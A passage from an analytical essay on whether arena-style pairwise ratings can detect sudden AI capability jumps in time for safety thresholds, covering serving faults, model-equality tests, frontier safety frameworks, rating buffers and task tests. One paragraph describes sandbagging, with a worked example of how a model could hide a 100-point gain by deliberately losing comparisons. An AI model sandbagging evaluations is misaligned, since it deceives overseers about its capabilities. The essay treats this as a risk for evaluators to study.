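User complaints were the main signal both times. In 2025 they began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. Its own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine.

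The first 2025 fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if the model had lost every affected comparison, its win rate would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, or about 3 rating points. A CUSUM designed for a drop that small, with one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, would need about 6,200 comparisons to detect it. False alarms would come nearly as quickly, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of a drop.

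A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault worse on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it had affected an arena's requests at that rate, and the model had lost every affected comparison, the model's win rate in that hour would have implied a rating drop of about 56 points. A pooled rating with thousands of old votes would hardly have moved in that hour, or in the few days before the fix.

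The 2026 complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The three changes affected different shares of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. Fortune (2026) quotes a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". *Mystery solved* (2026), an unsigned article, reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, had examined 6,852 session files and more than 234,000 tool calls. Her check was larger than most individual models' arena records would allow.

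Arena ratings could not have helped much in that case, because Arena tests models through their APIs and Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API. Voters would therefore have judged Claude's answers from an unchanged service while Claude Code users had a worse product.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

A user who only wants to know whether a model changed can compare its answers from two dates, without using votes. This comparison tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings.

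Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the service and from a trusted reference copy. They then measure how similar the answers are:

difference = similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers and can be calculated with a simple comparison of character strings. If both sets come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four.

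Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, though the answers were not necessarily worse.

A closed model has no public reference copy, so the tester must save its answers in advance. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples from different dates with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method can also detect when a service that mixes answers from two models changes the proportions, as happens when a provider gradually moves users from one model to the other.

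*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* likewise uses an initial stage, which records the model's behaviour, and a detection stage, which the tester repeats. Low cost matters most in the detection stage because it may run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitors probabilities that vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so its method needs a statistical test instead of a check for equality.

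If such a test found a change, an arena could open a new entry for the model. The entry's first hundred or so votes would probably be enough to detect a 100-point jump. If they showed no difference, the change was probably too small, too narrow or too hard for voters to see.

These tests would also have had difficulty detecting the 2025 Claude fault. With 0.8% of requests affected, 100 independent test requests would have had only a 55% chance of producing at least one bad answer. The requests were also not fully independent, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later requests in it tended to go there too. One tester could therefore see many faulty answers while another saw none.

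## What this means for safety thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework or rule requires some action, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A rating that is slow to reflect a jump in ability matters more in a safety framework than on a leaderboard, because it could leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

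### What triggers an evaluation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes its four thresholds in words rather than rating points. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. A third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to make catastrophic sabotage plausible, and the last covers the automation of research.

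The research threshold is the closest to being numerical. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities as a whole improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also described their levels in words. A lagging rating would therefore matter for these frameworks only if developers used ratings to judge whether a model had reached a level, or as an early signal that a full evaluation is due.

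The frameworks have used different rules to decide when to test. Several rely on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

| Framework | When to assess a model again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | each doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | each sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
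| Anthropic, October 2024 | each fourfold rise in effective compute, with intervals of up to six months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses in between for some models |

Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

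According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and neither provision refers to ratings.

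A model's ability can change between tests held at fixed intervals. Chen and colleagues measured an average gain of about 16 points a month on Chatbot Arena. At that pace, the average model gains 49 points in three months and 98 in six.

### Giving a rating a fixed meaning

A measurement can support a safety threshold only if its scores have a fixed meaning, it tests the right skill, and the model performs at its full ability. The evaluator also needs to know how likely the measurement is to miss a threshold crossing, and needs the result before the decision that depends on it.

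A rating on a public leaderboard has no fixed meaning, because only the differences between ratings determine the predicted win rates. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards at a rating of 1600. If every model's ability rose by the equivalent of 100 points, the ratings would stay the same and no additional model would reach the threshold. If the operator held the average rating constant and retired the weakest models, every remaining rating would fall although no model had changed.

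Anchors solve this problem. The evaluator stores the weights and settings of a few models and rates new models relative to them. With several anchors, a fault in one shows up as a change in its results against the others. The prompts and judges also have to stay the same, because anchors only keep the opponents fixed.

Anchors also become too weak to be useful. At 16 points a month, the field gets 400 points ahead of an anchor in about two years, and a comparison across that gap gives a third as much information as one between equally rated models. The evaluator then has to add newer anchors and link them to the old ones, and each link adds error.

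Even a perfectly stable scale doesn't show which rating is dangerous. For that, the evaluator has to connect ratings to real tasks. One way is to treat each task as an opponent with a difficulty D on the rating scale:

P(model completes the task) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − D) / 400))

A fixed task is a good anchor because its difficulty does not change. If a set of hazardous tasks has a difficulty of 1600, a model rated 1600 completes about half of them. The evaluator has to estimate this difficulty from models that have attempted the tasks. The estimate carries over to a new model only if general ability and the hazardous skill rise together.

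Collecting more comparisons may not make a rating much better at predicting a model's hazardous skill. Suppose the hazardous skill of models with the same rating varies with a standard deviation of 60 points. With 1,000 comparisons, the rating has a standard error of 11 points, so the total uncertainty is √(11² + 60²), or about 61 points. More comparisons would reduce only the 11-point error, so the total would never fall below 60.

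In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam presents evidence that this kind of gap is large. He compares forecasts based on general capability measures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of research tasks a model can complete. His argument is about benchmark indexes and METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people, but arena ratings are even further removed from research work.

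### The right skill and full effort

An overall arena rating averages over so many topics that a large gain in a rare skill hardly changes it. A separate board for hazardous questions may not show a gain in a hazardous skill either, because released models often have filters that block such questions. A model that refuses to answer loses the comparison, so its rating would reflect its safeguards instead of its ability. To measure the ability, an evaluator needs private access to the model with those safeguards off.

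Results also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the program that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. If these were win rates, the difference would be about 1,100 Elo points.

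Arena voters type a question and judge the first answer, without trying to elicit the model's best performance. Developers can also fail to elicit it. Anthropic (2026) found in a review of its first year under the policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes it among the threats it assesses. In the running example, the improved model could hide its whole 100-point gain by deliberately losing about 22% of the comparisons it would otherwise have won. Its win rate would fall from 64% to 50%, and collecting more comparisons would not reveal the gain.

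### The chance of a missed crossing

Error rates are easier to estimate for pairwise tests. An evaluator can choose a false-alarm interval in advance, then calculate how many comparisons it will take to detect a jump of a given size, such as 126 for a 100-point jump. These figures account only for sampling noise, but most threshold decisions are made with less information about error rates.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case relied on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because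 of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so in future. Late detection is therefore a problem for expert judgement as well as for ratings.

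### An answer before the decision

Public votes usually come too late for the decisions that matter most. A new model needs one to four days to collect Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, but its developer may already have been using it internally for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that METR studied. One finished training in July 2026, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. All three were still unreleased in early November, so Arena voters could not have rated them unless Anthropic had entered them anonymously.

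According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally. A pairwise test can help with the decision on internal use if the company runs it privately, but not with the decision to start training, because there is no model to compare yet. The assessment before training has to rely on a forecast.

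### What ratings can do that task tests can't

Tests with a fixed set of tasks eventually become too easy. If a model that completes 98% of a test's tasks improves by 100 rating points, its success rate rises to only 98.9%, and an evaluator would need about 1,360 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Against an opponent as strong as the model was before it improved, 77 decisive comparisons are enough. A rating has no fixed ceiling as long as strong opponents exist, and a model's predecessor is usually strong enough.

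METR, whose task suite is among the best known, has run into this limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR responded by adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

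Open-ended work often has no pass mark that a computer can check. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. A pass-or-fail test would give every model zero, but a comparison could still show that one failed design was better than another. That would help track progress, but not decide whether any model had reached a useful level.

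Comparisons are also easy to repeat. METR set the difficulty of its original tasks by timing human testers, so longer tasks need more human work. A comparison, by contrast, needs only one judgment, and the evaluator can collect another hundred whenever the model changes. Language-model judges further reduce the work of collecting judgments, but they have the biases described earlier. Comparisons also reach a ceiling if the judges can no longer tell which of two excellent answers is better.

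### Safety research that uses pairwise ratings

Research on risk already uses ratings. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read, and rated each debater by how often it persuaded the judge. Training debaters to be more persuasive helped judges identify the truth, and human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% without it. The rating directly measures persuasiveness, the skill of interest here, but only relative to the other debaters and that kind of judge.

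*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses arena ratings to predict how well models will perform as agents on multi-step tasks. The method predicts the best rating at a future date, then converts that rating into a success rate on tests of programming, cybersecurity and AI research. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, at the start of 2026.

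Both steps assume smooth change. The first would fail if ability rose suddenly, and the second would fail if training aimed at agent tasks raised success rates without a matching rise in arena ratings. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecast might be too conservative because it leaves out recent gains from using more computation per answer.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. They model skill at each game as a curve that stays flat at first as general ability increases, then rises, then flattens again. A 100-point jump in a general rating can therefore leave a particular skill unchanged or raise it a lot, depending on where the model starts on that curve. When the supervisor is 400 points weaker in general ability, they estimate that oversight would succeed about 52% of the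 time in a debate game and 9% to 14% in three others.

### Sharp steps on a smooth trend

Scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, gives a best score of 0.50% among the models available when the test was released in March. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on 24 July. Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness on 3 September.

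The Epoch Capabilities Index rose much more steadily over the same period. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 for the trend since September 2024. (Epoch's points are not Elo points.)

The two pictures are compatible because the index and the test measure different things on different scales. The index assumes that

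score on a benchmark = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a number that sets how steeply the score rises. When capability is far below the difficulty, the score stays near zero however much the model improves. It then climbs quickly once capability approaches the difficulty. Converting the ARC-AGI-3 scores into log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), removes this effect of the curve:

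| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | +0.5 |

The log-odds rose by about 4.5 in the first four months and 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month throughout. A steady rise in ability can therefore account for all three scores. But three scores are weak evidence for any curve, and small errors in a score near zero change its log-odds a lot. For example, the best score in the paper's original version was 0.37%, which would move the first log-odds value to −5.6.

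Averaging can also hide a real jump. If a model suddenly masters one benchmark out of forty and stays the same on the rest, the index hardly changes.

Whether an index looks steady can also depend on which models it includes. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public Anthropic models alone could show a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Epoch's index follows the best models from all companies, so its steadier trend does not contradict METR's estimate.

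Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

For a safety threshold, how fast the dangerous skill improves matters more than how smoothly an index rises. If a skill improved as fast as the ARC-AGI-3 scores, a success rate of 5% at the time of one Risk Report could reach 51% three months later and 96% after six months.

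### A trigger below the threshold

One response is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Let T be the threshold, J the largest jump expected before the next test, and SE the standard error of the rating. For a 95% chance of acting whenever the next jump could take the model over the threshold, the evaluator acts at a rating of

T − (J + 1.645 × SE)

A fit to the model's last 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 11 points. With J = 100, the buffer is 100 + 1.645 × 11, or about 118 points. If the threshold is 1600, the developer must act at 1482.

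Some triggers will be unnecessary, because a model more than 100 points below the threshold could not have reached it by the next test:

| True distance below the threshold (points) | Chance of a trigger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 110 | 77% |
| 118 | 50% |
| 136 | 5% |
| 150 | 0.2% |

Repeated testing raises these chances. A model that stays 136 points below the threshold has about a 40% chance of triggering it at least once in ten separate tests.

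The larger drawback is that the rule takes effect long before most models become dangerous. At 16 points a month, 118 points equal about seven months of ordinary progress. The rule would also affect many models at once on a crowded leaderboard. Moondra and colleagues found that the top 50 models on Arena's live board in May 2026 spanned 50 points. If a regulator had set a threshold 60 points above the leader, the trigger would have been 58 points below the leader, so all 50 models would have set it off.

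Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 shrinks the buffer only from 118 points to 106, because most of the buffer comes from J. Testing more often lowers J if ability rises gradually, but not if a single update causes the whole jump.

J is also hard to estimate. If 20 past upgrades are on record and the next one comes from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being larger than all of them. A new training method could make past upgrades a poor guide to the next one, and an error in J matters more than the sampling error. Uncertainty about the link between ratings and the hazardous skill also widens the buffer, to about 200 points with the total uncertainty of 61 points from the earlier example.

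The rule works only if all the comparisons come from the current version of the model. Suppose a model 150 points below the threshold jumps by 100, leaving it 50 points below. A fit that pools 10,000 comparisons from before the jump with 1,000 from after it would still place the model 141 points below, and the rule would not trigger.

Anthropic's early policy included a similar buffer, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

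Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has required an argument that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold, without setting a fixed distance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), this requirement replaced prespecified evaluations, which Anthropic said might miss emerging risks or be too cautious.

The company has also acted on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company announced it had met its research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast has the same purpose as the 118-point buffer, but outsiders can't calculate how often such a judgement will be wrong.

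### Other ways to catch a crossing

A developer can test every new version of its own model before anyone uses it, so it doesn't need a rating to find out that the model has changed, and it avoids the problem of old results. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment. Amodei's proposal would add mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders and let regulators block a deployment. The developer still has to decide what counts as a new version, because a new tool or system prompt can raise ability without new training.

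Full evaluations take a lot of resources, so developers reserve some of them for models that seem much stronger. Under Anthropic's policy, an extra analysis depends on the company itself determining that a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks, and it needs some evidence to decide this. Comparing the old and new versions directly can provide that evidence and takes far fewer resources. The developer can use prompts from the hazardous field so that other topics don't dilute the result.

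Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large gain made in small steps. The 77-comparison test that usually detects a 100-point gain has only about a 13% chance of detecting a 20-point one, so ten 20-point upgrades could add up to 200 points with few alarms. The developer should instead compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation. After ten upgrades, the newest version would win 76% of those comparisons, and the test would almost certainly detect the gain.

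Fixed anchors serve the same purpose when several developers or an outside evaluator need a common scale. They show how much a model's rating has changed since the last full evaluation, but not whether the model can carry out a dangerous task.

Task tests with absolute pass marks can show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a suitable measure, although OpenAI doesn't use it as a pass mark. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Unlike a rating, these success rates don't depend on how good rival models are. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run and serve models, and a single overall rating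 would hide that difference.

The evaluator has to allow for chance here too. Suppose a framework requires action once a model can complete half of a set of hazardous tasks. To have less than a 5% chance of clearing a model that has reached this threshold, an evaluator who tests it on 100 independent tasks should clear it only if it completes 41 or fewer. About one time in eight, the evaluator would then fail to clear a model whose true success rate is only 36%, which is 100 Elo points below the threshold.

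For some skills, even rare success is dangerous. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.
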